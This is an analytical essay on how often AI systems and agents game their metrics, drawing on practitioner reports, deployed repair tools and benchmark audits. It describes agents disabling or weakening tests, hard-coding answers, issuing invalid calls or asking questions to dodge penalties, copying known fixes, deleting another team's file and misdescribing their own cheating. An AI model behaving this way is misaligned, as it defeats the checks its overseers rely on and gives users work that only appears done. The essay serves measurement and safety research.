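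These reports concern training, and much of the work they describe happens before it starts, when the builders look for exploits and close them. Barber and Denain don't say how many of the 18 people raised the problem, or what share of tasks or attempts it affects.

A rare problem can be worth worrying about if it does a lot of damage. Several interviewees wanted tasks that the model solves at least 2% to 3% of the time, because it learns nothing from a task it always fails. If a model solves a task honestly in 2% of attempts and exploits the grader in only 1%, a third of the successful attempts are exploits, and training reinforces them along with the honest ones. Bad tasks also waste money. Interviewees put the price of a task at $200 to $2,000, and the company Mechanize estimates that training uses about $2,400 of computing per task.

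Concern about exploits may itself keep their rate down, since worried builders test for them. Start-ups that sell robust tasks also have a commercial reason to stress the danger. They often can't see what happens after a sale, and one founder said it would be hard to tell how much customers use the tasks for reinforcement learning, if at all.

### Exploits in a model that learns from its users

Cursor sells a code editor with its own AI model, Composer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a training cycle of about five hours in which the company releases a version of the model, converts users' responses into rewards, updates the model and tests the result. An exploit that Composer learns this way can appear in training and in the deployed system at almost the same time.

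Composer learned to exploit the reward in at least two ways. It reads files and runs commands by issuing *tool calls*, which are formatted instructions to other programs. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call, so Composer learned to avoid bad scores by issuing invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail.

A simple scoring rule shows why this raised Composer's average score. Suppose a success scores 1, a failure scores −1 and a discarded example scores 0. If Composer has a 20% chance of success, an honest attempt scores 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average, so a broken call, which is discarded, scores higher. The same is true of any task with less than an even chance of success. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as bad outcomes, but Jackson and colleagues don't explain how the company found it.

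The other exploit was harder to fix. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user a clarifying question, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor could not treat every question as a failure, because some requests are ambiguous. The company noticed the problem by monitoring the share of responses with edits, which falls steeply if nobody intervenes. It then changed the reward to keep that share stable.

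Both exploits probably reached users, but Jackson and colleagues don't say how many people they affected or for how long.

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes gaming a bigger risk but also more likely to be caught. A model that cheats in a simulated task gets a higher score, but real users want their work done, so each exploit "essentially becomes a bug report". This is plausible for exploits that annoy users, as long as the reward reflects their annoyance. But Composer's two exploits were rewarded even with real users present, because Cursor's way of turning user reactions into rewards was flawed. Users are also unlikely to complain about an exploit they can't see, such as a weakened test that now passes.

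Cursor's evidence of improvement has a similar weakness. In a comparison on live traffic, the persistence of Composer's edits in users' code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. If Cursor calculates persistence as a share of the edits made, a model can raise it by avoiding risky edits, as Composer had already learned to do.

Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes odd behaviour at an earlier stage, during reinforcement learning on simulated coding sessions. The model began leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments, and at some point it stopped using any tool except the terminal. Cursor monitors training for such habits and adds rewards to discourage them. Cursor doesn't say whether either habit raised the model's score, so these may not be cases of gaming.

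Cursor's accounts of faults in its own product are fairly credible, because it has little commercial reason to invent them. But companies usually prefer to describe faults they have already fixed. Cursor also has not published how many rewards it tried or how many versions it checked, so readers cannot calculate from its examples how often these faults occur.

### Repair programs whose patches engineers review

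Several companies run repair programs on their own software. They rely on engineers to stop bad patches from reaching a product, because neither tests nor the automatic detectors that Williams and colleagues compared in 2026 reliably identify correct patches.

Facebook's SapFix proposes patches for bugs in the company's apps. Facebook's *Finding and fixing software bugs automatically with SapFix and Sapienz* reports that engineers always decide whether to deploy a patch and have accepted some. It also reports that developers fixed the problem in about three quarters of bug reports from Sapienz, a related program that finds faults. That figure measures the quality of the bug reports, not of SapFix's patches.

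The financial data company Bloomberg has published acceptance rates for Fixie, a program that offers standard fixes for common small bugs and learns others from past changes by human programmers. Each fix has to pass automatic checks before at least one engineer reviews it. *On the Introduction of Automatic Program Repair in Bloomberg* (Kirbas, Windels and colleagues, 2021) reports that engineers accepted 61 of 127 suggestions (48%) while the company was changing its build systems.

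The other 66 suggestions were not necessarily wrong, let alone exploits. Engineers sometimes rejected one type of fix because it used a newer form of C++ that their older compilers could not handle. Fixie also had little opportunity to game anything compared with an agent that can rewrite the tests, because its learned patterns produced only 5 to 20 candidate fixes for the chosen types of bug.

Acceptance at Bloomberg also depends heavily on how suggestions reach engineers. *User-Centric Deployment of Automated Program Repair at Bloomberg* (Williams, Mechtaev and colleagues, 2023) reports that engineers accepted only 5% to 8% of the changes from a tool that sent them unprompted proposals to remove old feature switches during daily work. The figure was 75% for B-Assist, a newer tool that comments on code an engineer is already changing, but it came from interviews in which 11 engineers looked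 at ten chosen suggestions and said what they would do. The researchers had written or planted the faulty code in seven of the ten.

*Towards Developer-Centered Automatic Program Repair* (Winter, Nowack and colleagues, 2022) quotes one of Fixie's developers as saying that how and when a change appears may be "even more important than the correctness". Engineers in the same study were happy to use imperfect fixes as starting points. An acceptance rate can therefore overestimate or underestimate the share of patches that are correct.

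Google's repair agent, FlowAgent, provides clearer evidence of gaming in a deployed system. *Catching Developers in the Flow* (Ziftci, Greene and colleagues, 2026) describes the agent, which is based on a version of Google's Gemini model. When a programmer's change fails a test, FlowAgent looks for a fix that makes the test pass. It can edit the test as well as the program, which is sometimes the right fix because the test may be out of date.

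Ziftci and colleagues found that FlowAgent had gamed the tests in some of the fixes that developers looked at but did not apply. It marked a failing test as one to ignore, or wrapped a check in code that hid any failure. In other cases it undid the programmer's own change. A milder example replaced a check that should have required exactly 3 messages with one that accepted any number above 2. They say that FlowAgent sometimes disables tests despite clear instructions, though the prompt template in their paper does not explicitly forbid this and suggests that the agent might update the tests' expected values. They are adding a step to catch fixes that remove tests or undo the programmer's change.

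They don't say how common such fixes are. Before the launch, three experienced developers reviewed FlowAgent's fixes for 195 randomly selected test failures and judged 131 (67%) correct and the other 64 wrong or not quite right. If the developers spotted every case of gaming, the gaming rate in this sample was at most 33% and could have been far lower. The developers had not written the code, so they may have misjudged some fixes.

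FlowAgent then offered fixes for 295,508 changes. Developers applied 28,554 of the fixes and never opened the ones for 78% of the changes. If 67% of the fixes were correct, as in the sample, about 198,000 were correct, nearly seven times as many as developers applied. Most of the unused fixes were probably correct, so the number of unused fixes is weak evidence about gaming.

Meta has published similar figures for a repair agent based on its Llama model. In a three-month trial described in *Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale* (2025), engineers reviewed 80% of the generated fixes, and 25.5% of all the fixes went into production.

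| | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Looked at, as a share of fixes offered | 22% | 80% |
| Accepted, as a share of fixes offered | 10% | 26% |
| Accepted, as a share of fixes looked at | 44% | 32% |

The last figure for Meta assumes that engineers reviewed every fix they accepted. Meta's agent looks better than Google's if we divide by all the fixes offered, but worse if we divide only by those that somebody reviewed. None of these percentages measures the rate of gaming, because an engineer may reject an honest fix that arrived too late or accept a weakened test without noticing.

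Whether a gamed fix counts as gaming in deployment also depends on which system we mean. FlowAgent is a deployed system, so if it proposes disabling a test, that is gaming in deployment even if the developer refuses. If we are counting exploits in the software that Google's customers use, the developer stopped the exploit before release.

### Simulated designs and online experiments

Engineers also optimise physical designs against simulators. Some programs decide where to put material in a part to make it as stiff as possible for its weight. With a simple simulation, they often produce a fine checkerboard of solid and empty squares, because the simulation overestimates how stiff this pattern is. Engineers have known about the problem for decades and routinely add filters that prevent it, so the exploit normally disappears before anyone makes the part. There seems to be no published count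 of how many design projects run into such exploits, or how many products contain one.

Large websites test a change by showing it to a random group of users and comparing their behaviour with everyone else's. Microsoft researchers reported in 2012 that a bug in one such test made the search engine Bing return very poor results. Searches per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%, because people searched again and clicked on more advertisements. Nobody had optimised for these numbers, so this was a case of flawed metrics rather than gaming, but a system that automatically kept any change that raised them would have kept the bug.

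Companies that run such experiments usually have records of all of them, including the ones that changed nothing, so they could calculate how often a change that raised the metric turned out to harm users. No such rate appears to be public.

### Asking and watching people who design rewards

A few researchers have studied practitioners systematically instead of relying on their anecdotes. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) examined published reward functions for self-driving cars and developed eight simple checks for flaws, which a reader can apply before an agent exploits anything. They report that flaws were prevalent, and that similar flaws "anecdotally" seem common elsewhere in reinforcement learning.

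They also asked the research teams how they had designed their rewards. All eight teams that described their process had used trial and error, adjusting the reward until the agent behaved satisfactorily. This can remove an exploit from both the system and the published record, because readers see only the final reward, and often not all of it. Of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues studied most closely, only one fully specified the reward and the other settings that define the task.

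Booth, Knox and colleagues came closer to measuring a rate in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023). They surveyed 24 people who had designed a reward function in the previous year, recruited from two large companies' AI research divisions and two American universities. Twenty-two had used trial and error. Seven said they had seen the agent exploit a loophole in the reward and had changed the reward to close it.

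Booth and colleagues first asked each person about their most recent work, so the answers can be read as 7 of 24 projects, or 29%. The sample was not random, and even a random sample this small would be compatible with a true share of anywhere from 13% to 51%. The researchers don't report how many people declined to take part.

The wording may also have affected the count. The only answer that mentioned a loophole applied only if the designer had closed it, so someone who had noticed a loophole and left it alone had no suitable option except "Other". Eighteen people had watched the agent's behaviour after training, but some of the rest may have seen only its scores and missed an exploit. All seven known exploits were at the training stage, and many of the projects were research, so the 29% is not a rate for deployed systems.

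In a separate study, Booth and colleagues watched 30 people, most of them students with experience of reinforcement learning, design a reward for an agent in a small simulated world. The agent's goal was to spend as much time as possible not hungry, but it could eat only when it wasn't thirsty, and food and water were in different corners. Participants chose four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. They had an hour, and a $10 bonus gave them some reason to do well.

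Sixteen of the 30 participants (53%) submitted a reward whose best policy did not achieve the goal in every layout of the world. One participant gave 0.3 points for each step the agent was hungry but not thirsty, and took away 1 point when it was both. The best policy for this reward was to stay at the water and keep drinking, because a trip to the food risked losing points on a long walk back while thirsty. Most participants had ranked how good each situation was without working out how the points would add up over time.

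The 53% is the share of metrics that were flawed, not the share of agents that gamed them. Booth and colleagues calculated the best possible policy for each reward, which a real agent might never have found. The share also depends on the layout. When food and water were in neighbouring corners, only 5 of the 30 rewards (17%) failed.

The paper's other headline figure is that 15 of 22 participants (68%) "overfit" their rewards, meaning that at least one of the other rewards they had tried worked much better with some standard learning algorithm. This figure doesn't measure gaming, because an agent can learn slowly from an overfitted reward without exploiting it.

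### How practitioners' reports differ from catalogues

Practitioners' reports have an advantage over catalogues because they can cover ordinary projects as well as strange ones. But most of the people who know about gaming in commercial systems can't speak freely. Barber and Denain describe the market for training tasks as largely closed to outsiders. An engineer who isn't allowed to discuss a project can't report that it went well either, so confidentiality can distort the count of all projects as well as the count of exploits.

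Commercial interest can bias reports in either direction. A company that sells protection against gaming benefits if customers think gaming is common, while a company that sells the trained model prefers them to think it is rare or already fixed. Catalogues that draw on company reports share this problem.

Many fixes leave no record. A designer who changes a reward after watching one bad run may never write down why, and a year later may remember the change as ordinary tuning. Bloomberg keeps a record of fixes that its engineers reject, but they could have rejected a fix because it was incorrect, badly timed or unnecessary. A company's records can provide a rate of gaming only if somebody noted the reasons for these decisions.

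Interviews, like catalogues, miss the exploits that nobody notices, and interviewing more people doesn't help. Somebody has to check the systems' work again to find these exploits.

### A survey that could yield a rate

To estimate what share of projects release a system that games its metric, a survey would first need a *sampling frame*, a list from which to choose at random. The best frame would be a list of projects from company records, such as every system that went into use after a team optimised it against an automatic metric. One system with one intended use would count as one project, however many training runs it needed.

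If companies won't share such lists, researchers could survey a sample of people, but large teams would then have too much influence. For example, 100 projects might have ten people each, with gaming in 40 of them, and another 400 might have one person each, with gaming in 20. The true rate is 60 of 500, or 12%. In a random sample of the 1,400 people, the expected rate would be 30%, because 420 of them worked on a project with gaming. The researchers can correct this by weighting each answer by one divided by the size of the team.

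The *look-back period* should be short enough for people to remember their projects and long enough for exploits to be discovered. The survey could cover projects released between 6 and 18 months earlier, and ask about everything that happened in them up to the day of the interview. Respondents should list all their projects from that period before they learn that the survey is about gaming. Otherwise they may forget the dull projects, or include a memorable exploit from three years ago. If someone has too many projects to discuss, the interviewer should pick some at random.

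The questions also need to define the event precisely. An interviewer could ask, "Did the system score well on its metric in a way that defeated the purpose you had set for it?" They would ask this separately about training, the final tests before release, and real use. Respondents should state the purpose first, so that they don't adjust it to fit the result. Poor performance, ordinary bugs and overfitted rewards would not count. Respondents should also be able to answer "don't know", and to say whether anyone had examined the system's behaviour or only its score.

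Some checking would still be necessary. Suppose respondents report gaming in 60 of 400 projects, or 15%. Independent engineers then examine a random 50 of the other 340 and find gaming in 5. That suggests respondents missed about 34 cases, for a total of 94 and a rate of 24%. Because the audit is small, uncertainty about the missed cases alone gives a 95% range of about 18% to 34% for the overall rate.

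Refusals could cause even more uncertainty. If only 40% of the chosen projects take part and 15% of those report gaming, the share among all the chosen projects could be anywhere from 6% to 66%, depending on how many of those that refused would have reported it too. An independent body could reduce refusals by collecting the answers and publishing only totals.

The survey could also let people answer without revealing anything about their own project. Each respondent tosses a coin in private, says "yes" if it lands heads, and answers truthfully if it lands tails. If 56% say "yes", the true share is about 2 × (56% − 50%) = 12%. Nobody can tell whether a particular "yes" came from the coin or was a truthful answer. However, the survey would need about nine times as many respondents to be as precise as one that asked directly, and the researchers could no longer use people's answers to choose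 projects for an audit.

A survey of 400 projects could estimate a rate of around 10% to within about 3 percentage points, if the projects were a random sample and the answers were accurate. It would be much less useful for exploits that survive into deployed systems, if these are rare. If 4 of the 400 projects had such an exploit, the estimate would be 1%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 0.3% to 2.5%.

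## Measuring gaming in controlled tests of current AI agents

A survey can only count the gaming that people noticed and remember. Researchers who test AI agents can record every run in full, so they know the number of exploits and the total number of runs. Even so, the gaming rates they have published for recent agents range from 0% to 100%.

Most of these tests follow a similar procedure. The testers choose a set of tasks and either plant a flaw in the grading or look for gaming without planting one. They decide what to tell the agent, run each model on the tasks, often several times, and label each run as gaming or not. They report the share of gaming runs, ideally with a margin of error. Each of these choices can change the measured rate severalfold, even for the same model.

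### Unfair tests and harder work

A few unusual tasks can largely determine the measured rate of gaming. The benchmark *EvilGenie* has 154 hard programming problems, and the agent can read and edit the tests that score its work. The tests are fair for 145 of the problems, but the other nine problems are ambiguous. Their tests reject some valid answers or break the problem's own rules, so an honest solution may fail. The researchers tried three commercial coding agents on every problem and counted a run as gaming if the agent wrote expected answers into its code or tampered with the tests.

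| | Clear problems (145) | Ambiguous problems (9) |
|---|---|---|
| Codex (OpenAI) | 0.7% | 44% |
| Claude Code (Anthropic) | 2.1% | 33% |
| Gemini CLI (Google) | 0.7% | 22% |

Codex gamed one clear problem and four ambiguous ones. Ambiguous problems make up only 6% of the set, but leaving them out lowers Codex's overall gaming rate from 3.2% to 0.7%.

Agents also game more when tasks are harder to complete honestly. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested 13 models on multi-step jobs such as cleaning data, searching logs and speeding up programs. The exploit rate ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Thaman then made the steps harder, with more data and tighter limits on time and memory, without changing the available exploits. The rate rose for all 13 models. OpenAI's o3 went from 11.8% to 19.6%, and the two Claude models went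 from 0% to 1.8% and 1.2%.

Gaming can therefore seem to decline if models improve while the benchmark stays the same. *EvilGenie* found lower rates of gaming in Anthropic's more recent reasoning models than in its earlier ones, but could not rule out that the gaming had only moved to harder tasks.

Thaman's test also includes two models, DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero, that share an architecture and the same initial training. V3 then learned mainly by imitating examples, and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning. V3 used exploits in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero in 13.9%. This fits the idea that reinforcement learning teaches models to exploit their metrics, but the two models' later training also differed in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate its effect. According to Thaman, the two Claude models that used no exploits were also trained partly with reinforcement learning, so it doesn't always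 lead to a high rate.

### Planted flaws and existing ones

When testers plant a flaw, they know that every run had an opportunity for gaming, and they can program the environment to detect gaming without a judge. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* plants four kinds of flaw in 21 text games. In some games the agent can find a file with the solution or exploit a bug in the rules. In two-player games it can read its opponent's instructions or change them.

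Across 12 models, the average rate ranged from 3.8% for changing the opponent's instructions to 34.8% for exploiting a bug. The models differed less from one another, with averages over the four flaws ranging from 8.5% to 28.5%. One small model, GPT-5.4-mini, never used three of the flaws but exploited a bug in 40% of its attempts. A test with only one kind of flaw would therefore have made it look either perfectly honest or like one of the worst models.

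The drawback is that the testers also decide how easy the flaw is to find and how tempting it is to use. Games differ greatly from most paid work, though *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) has since applied the method to realistic coding and command-line tasks.

Thaman copied a setup common in public benchmarks, where the agent can access files used for grading, and planted no additional flaws. Moving these files and tightening the checks cut the average rate of gaming from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the share of tasks completed hardly changed (83.2% before and 82.8% after). Two published rates could therefore differ eightfold only because the testers set up their grading differently.

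Testers can also make honest success impossible. In ImpossibleBench, a set of programming problems by Zhong and colleagues, each problem includes a test that requires a wrong answer. Correct code always fails this test, so an agent that passes has almost certainly gamed it. This makes gaming easy to label, but the benchmark measures how often agents game tasks that have no honest solution, and most ordinary tasks have one.

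### Instructions and examples

Prohibiting gaming in an agent's instructions usually reduces it. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, ran 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. The strictest set listed the forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. The tendency to cheat fell from 33.0% under the ordinary instructions to 8.5% under the strictest, but four models cheated more when told not to. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, prohibitions also reduced gaming but did not end it. Telling the agent that its existence depended on winning made little difference, though two models gamed less.

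Examples set by other agents can have a much larger effect. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with problems from ImpossibleBench. The instructions always forbade cheating on the tests and told agents to report any task they couldn't complete as specified. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated.

Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a file of each teammate's code from the previous round. The file labelled code that passed the visible tests as accepted. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

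The problems themselves could explain part of this gap, because cheats may appear in the file more often when a problem is easy to cheat on. But Vaid also planted cheats in the file, so that agents faced the same problems with and without an example. For GPT-5.6 Luna, the model in most of the experiments, one accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96%, and three raised it to 100%. For GPT-4.1, one accepted cheat raised it from 9% to 86%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

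The starting rate of 44% is much higher than the 7% for agents working alone. Vaid traced this kind of difference to one sentence, which told agents in teams that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. When lone agents received the same sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. Among team members who had an empty file and did not receive the sentence, 4 of 68 cheated.

Rejecting a cheat did not stop other agents from copying it. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them also cheated. Warnings worked better, at least when nobody had labelled the cheat as accepted. With one cheater among six teammates, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning from an honest teammate reduced this to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2.

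Most published rates come from agents working alone. Tested that way, GPT-5.6 Luna would have appeared to cheat rarely on these problems, even though nearly every agent in a team could be cheating after the first success.

### Which runs count

The measured rate of gaming can depend as much on how gaming is defined as on what the agent does. On *EvilGenie*'s clear problems, Claude Code tried to hard-code expected answers in three runs, the reported 2.1%. In two of those runs it still failed the visible tests, so it didn't score well on its metric. In another 20.7% of runs it wrote what the researchers call a heuristic solution, for example one that searches small cases properly but returns a fixed guess for large ones. The researchers regard heuristics as undesirable but not as reward hacking, since they may be an honest best effort.

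The same 145 runs therefore support at least four rates:

| What counts as gaming | Runs | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote in answers and passed the visible tests | 1 | 0.7% |
| Wrote in answers, passed or not | 3 | 2.1% |
| Wrote in answers or used a heuristic, and passed the visible tests | 7 | 4.8% |
| Wrote in answers or used a heuristic, passed or not | 33 | 22.8% |

The third row is closest to metric gaming as defined at the start, if we accept that the true objective is a general solution and that a heuristic doesn't meet it.

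Automatic detection also requires deciding what counts as gaming. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* counts opening the solution file as gaming, though the paper acknowledges that an agent may open files out of curiosity.

Researchers also have to check the labels. Vaid's detector was right about only 78% of the runs it flagged in the first experiment, so Vaid revised it, and language models then read all the flagged runs and a tenth of the rest. In *EvilGenie*, the researchers reviewed the flagged solutions but only spot-checked the others. The best judges agreed with human reviewers on nearly every clear problem, but 12 confirmed positive cases were too few to rank the judges reliably.

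An agent's own account is poor evidence of whether it cheated. According to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, models that had attempted to cheat described their behaviour as wrong less than half the time. Written reasoning is also incomplete evidence. Thaman found an explicit justification in 72% of exploits by models that show their reasoning. A monitor that caught only those exploits would miss the other 28%, and a true rate of 13.9% would appear as about 10%.

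### Binomial intervals and the rule of three

Even with perfect labels, a rate from a limited number of runs is uncertain. Codex gamed four of the nine ambiguous problems in *EvilGenie*, or 44%. A *binomial interval* gives the range of true rates reasonably compatible with such a count. The 95% interval here is 14% to 79%, because four or more cases in nine would occur only 2.5% of the time if the true rate were 14%, and four or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time if it were 79%.

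For Codex's single case in 145 clear problems, the interval is 0.02% to 3.8%. The two intervals are far apart, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference between clear and ambiguous problems, but the 44% is still an imprecise estimate.

A rate of zero also needs an interval. If the true rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of *n* runs without any gaming is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that still has a 5% chance of producing such a clean record satisfies

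*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05*

When *n* is large, the solution is approximately

*p = 3 / n*

Under the *rule of three*, the true rate could still be as high as about 3% after 100 clean runs, and it takes about 3,000 clean runs to bring the upper bound down to 0.1%.

Thaman counted each separately scored step and each chain of steps as one observation, which makes about 275 per model. For the two Claude models that showed no exploits, the rule of three (3 divided by the number of observations) gives an upper bound of 1.1% on the exploit rate. Thaman reports 1.3% because a two-sided interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, which changes the 3 to about 3.7.

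Thaman's check of the labels, a manual review of 50 runs that the software had not flagged, found no missed exploits. By the same rule, this result is compatible with missed exploits in up to 6% of unflagged runs, and 8 of the 13 models had measured rates below 6%. The review gives some reassurance about the software, but it can't show that a rate of 0% or 0.6% is accurate.

Small differences between low rates deserve little attention. DeepSeek-V3's interval is 0.1% to 2.6%, which includes GPT-4o's 0.9%. R1-Zero's interval is 10.0% to 18.5%, so the gap between the two DeepSeek models is far too large to be due to chance.

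### How many runs lie behind 0.8%?

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which publishes results from its own safety tests, including reward hacking results for 20 models. The tracker gives the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate is 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. At the high end, Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

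The tracker's front page doesn't give the number of runs per model. Faisal reports that the 25 scenarios are spread over 11 environments and that Gray Swan ran each variant of a scenario five times. If every scenario had one variant, there would be 125 runs per model and every rate would be a multiple of 0.8%. GPT-6.2 Sol's rate is 1.1%, so some scenarios must have more than one variant.

The precision of the best model's result depends heavily on the total number of runs. With 125 runs, 0.8% would be a single case of cheating, and the interval would be 0.02% to 4.4%, so the true rate could be several times the reported one. With 1,000 runs, it would be eight cases, and the interval would be about 0.4% to 1.6%. The gap between 0.8% and 62.8% would not be in doubt with either total.

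The average also doesn't show how the cheating is distributed across scenarios. An agent that cheats in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24 has the same 0.8% average as an agent that cheats in 0.8% of runs in every scenario. A customer whose work resembles that one scenario would see the first agent cheat far more often than the second.

Gray Swan's definition is fairly broad. According to Faisal, it includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one case, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

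### Repeated runs of the same task

The binomial interval is valid only if runs are independent, and repeated runs of one task usually aren't. An agent that finds an exploit in a task once will probably find it again, because the flaw is still there. In METR's 2025 tests, o3 gamed every run of one research task. METR would have learned almost nothing about how o3 behaves on other tasks by running that one another hundred times.

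Suppose testers run each task *m* times, for a total of *n* runs, and *ρ* is the correlation between runs of the same task. The number of independent runs that would be equally informative is approximately

*n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)*

Running 20 tasks 10 times each gives 200 runs. If the runs are unrelated, *ρ* is 0 and the effective sample size is 200. If *ρ* is 0.5, the 200 runs give about as much information as 36 independent runs. If every run of a task has the same outcome, *ρ* is 1 and the effective sample size is 20, the number of tasks.

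A record with no cheating is especially easy to overrate. By the rule of three, Claude Opus 5.5's 84 honest runs in Vaid's experiment give a 95% upper bound of 3.6% on its cheating rate. But in most of the experiments, Vaid ran each of 14 problems six times. If the outcome depended entirely on the problem, the effective sample size would be 14 and the upper bound would be about 20%. We can't tell which bound is closer to the truth, because with no cheating observed, we can't check whether it clusters by problem.

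Vaid's largest experiment used networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the code of six neighbours, and one agent in each network was planted to cheat. On one problem, cheating spread to 30% of agents when the honest ones stayed silent. On another, none of 3,055 agents cheated. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.1% on the cheating rate for the second problem, but applying that bound to the first would greatly underestimate the cheating there.

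Runs can also influence each other directly. In the Wordle sequences from *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, the three models almost always reused the hidden solution after using it once. Differences between the models could explain some of this pattern. If one model used the solution constantly and another never did, most uses would follow earlier ones even if no game affected the next. But a model that remembers where it found the solution can more easily use it in the next game, so the influence of earlier games probably explains at least part of the pattern.

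For a fixed budget, many tasks with one or two runs each give a better estimate of an average rate than a few tasks with many runs. Repeated runs help show whether an agent games a particular task occasionally or every time. When testers repeat tasks, they can avoid false precision by calculating a rate for each task and basing the uncertainty interval on the variation between tasks. Vaid compared agents with others that worked on the same problem, which prevents a few unusual problems from creating a difference between conditions.

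### Audits of ordinary benchmarks

Researchers can look for gaming in the records of tests built for other purposes, instead of building a test for it. These tests have no deliberately planted flaws, so the measured rate depends on how often existing benchmarks have flaws as well as how often agents exploit them. METR checked o3's runs this way and found gaming in 0.7% of runs on its general software tasks but roughly 30% on its AI research tasks.

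NIST used language models to search its old evaluation records for runs that had succeeded through cheating. It found such runs in at least 0.3% of records for Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges, and in about the same share for SWE-bench Verified, a test built on real software bugs. The figure was 4.8% for an internal version of CVE-Bench, another cybersecurity test. In that test, agents had crashed the target server instead of exploiting the intended weakness, and the grader accepted this as a success.

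These rates are lower bounds, and they depend on a threshold. NIST had several models rate their confidence in each finding from 1 to 10, and counted the findings whose ratings averaged at least 5. A higher threshold would have produced lower rates.

The 0.3% rate for Cybench combines very different models. NIST found three cases from GPT-5, one from o3 and none from any other model. Four cases are 0.3% of about 1,300 records. If GPT-5 had produced a tenth of those records, its rate would have been about 2.3%, nearly eight times the average. NIST ran the models different numbers of times, so the overall rate also depends on how many runs came from older models.

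Kouremetis contrasts NIST's 0.3% with a finding that 37.1% of passes involved cheating under ordinary instructions. The two figures have different denominators. On average, models passed 41.5% of tasks but solved only 26.1% without cheating, so about 15% of all runs were passes that involved cheating. That is around 50 times NIST's figure, rather than the more than 120 times suggested by the quoted percentages. Differences in the models, the tasks and the thoroughness of the audits could all have contributed to the remaining gap.

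AISI, the British institute, counted all attempts to cheat in its own cybersecurity tests, whether or not they succeeded. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates for five models, from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4's rate is based on 67 of 475 runs, with an interval of roughly 11% to 18% if the runs were independent. NIST counted only successes, so AISI's rates would be higher than NIST's even if the agents behaved identically. AISI treats its rates as lower bounds because its judge may have missed some attempts.

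A configuration mistake made one of AISI's tasks impossible. The model tried so persistently to get round the problem that it ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own systems, but it failed. Audits of ordinary benchmarks can also include impossible tasks by accident.

### Finding the known answer

The highest rate of gaming on an ordinary benchmark comes from SWE-bench Pro, which tests whether agents can fix real bugs in public software. Programmers have already fixed these bugs, so an agent with access to the internet or the project's later history may find the answer. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes an audit at Cursor of 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting. A judge read each run without knowing whether it had passed. In 63% of the successful runs, the model had retrieved the known fix instead of working it out.

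The model retrieved a fix in 63% of its successful runs, but it could probably have solved most of those problems without one. When Cursor removed the project history and blocked most of the internet, the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Successes with a retrieved fix made up about 55% of all runs (63% of 87.1%), so the score would have dropped to about 32% if the model could not have solved any of those problems by itself. The actual drop of 14 points suggests that the retrieved fix made the difference in only about a quarter of those runs.

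The fall may overstate the effect of gaming, because an agent without internet access also loses legitimate help, such as documentation. Cursor also has some interest in showing the weaknesses of public benchmarks, because it prefers its own private one. But its own model, Composer 2.5, lost 20.7 points under the same restrictions, and Cursor had no commercial reason to exaggerate that result.

The rate of gaming also varied between versions of the same model family. Claude Opus 4.6's score fell by less than one point when Cursor blocked access to the answers. According to Jain, instructions to work without stopping increased the number of attempts to cheat.

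Whether retrieving a fix counts as gaming depends on the purpose of the task. Cursor wanted to measure programming ability, and copying an existing fix defeats that purpose. A programmer who asks an agent to repair a bug would usually welcome a tested fix from the software's developers. Retrieving a fix can therefore count as gaming in 63% of successes on a benchmark but hardly ever in ordinary work.

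### Why the rates should not be pooled

The tests measured different things under different conditions, so combining all their results into one estimate would not necessarily make it more reliable.

| Test | Rate | Share of what | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| *EvilGenie* | 0.7% to 2.1% | Runs on clear problems | Fair tests that the agent can edit |
| Thaman | 0% to 13.9% | Steps and chains of steps | Standard difficulty, grading files within reach |
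| *Hack-Verifiable Environments* | 8.5% to 28.5% | Sequences of three games | Planted flaws, memory between games |
| Gray Swan | 0.8% to 62.8% | Runs, averaged over scenarios | 25 chosen scenarios, broad definition |
| AISI | 7.8% to 14.1% | Runs with an attempt to cheat | Cybersecurity tasks with strict limits |
| NIST | 0.3% to 4.8% | All runs, counting only successful cheating | A mixture of models and numbers of runs |
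| Jain | 63% | Successful runs of one model | Published fixes within reach |
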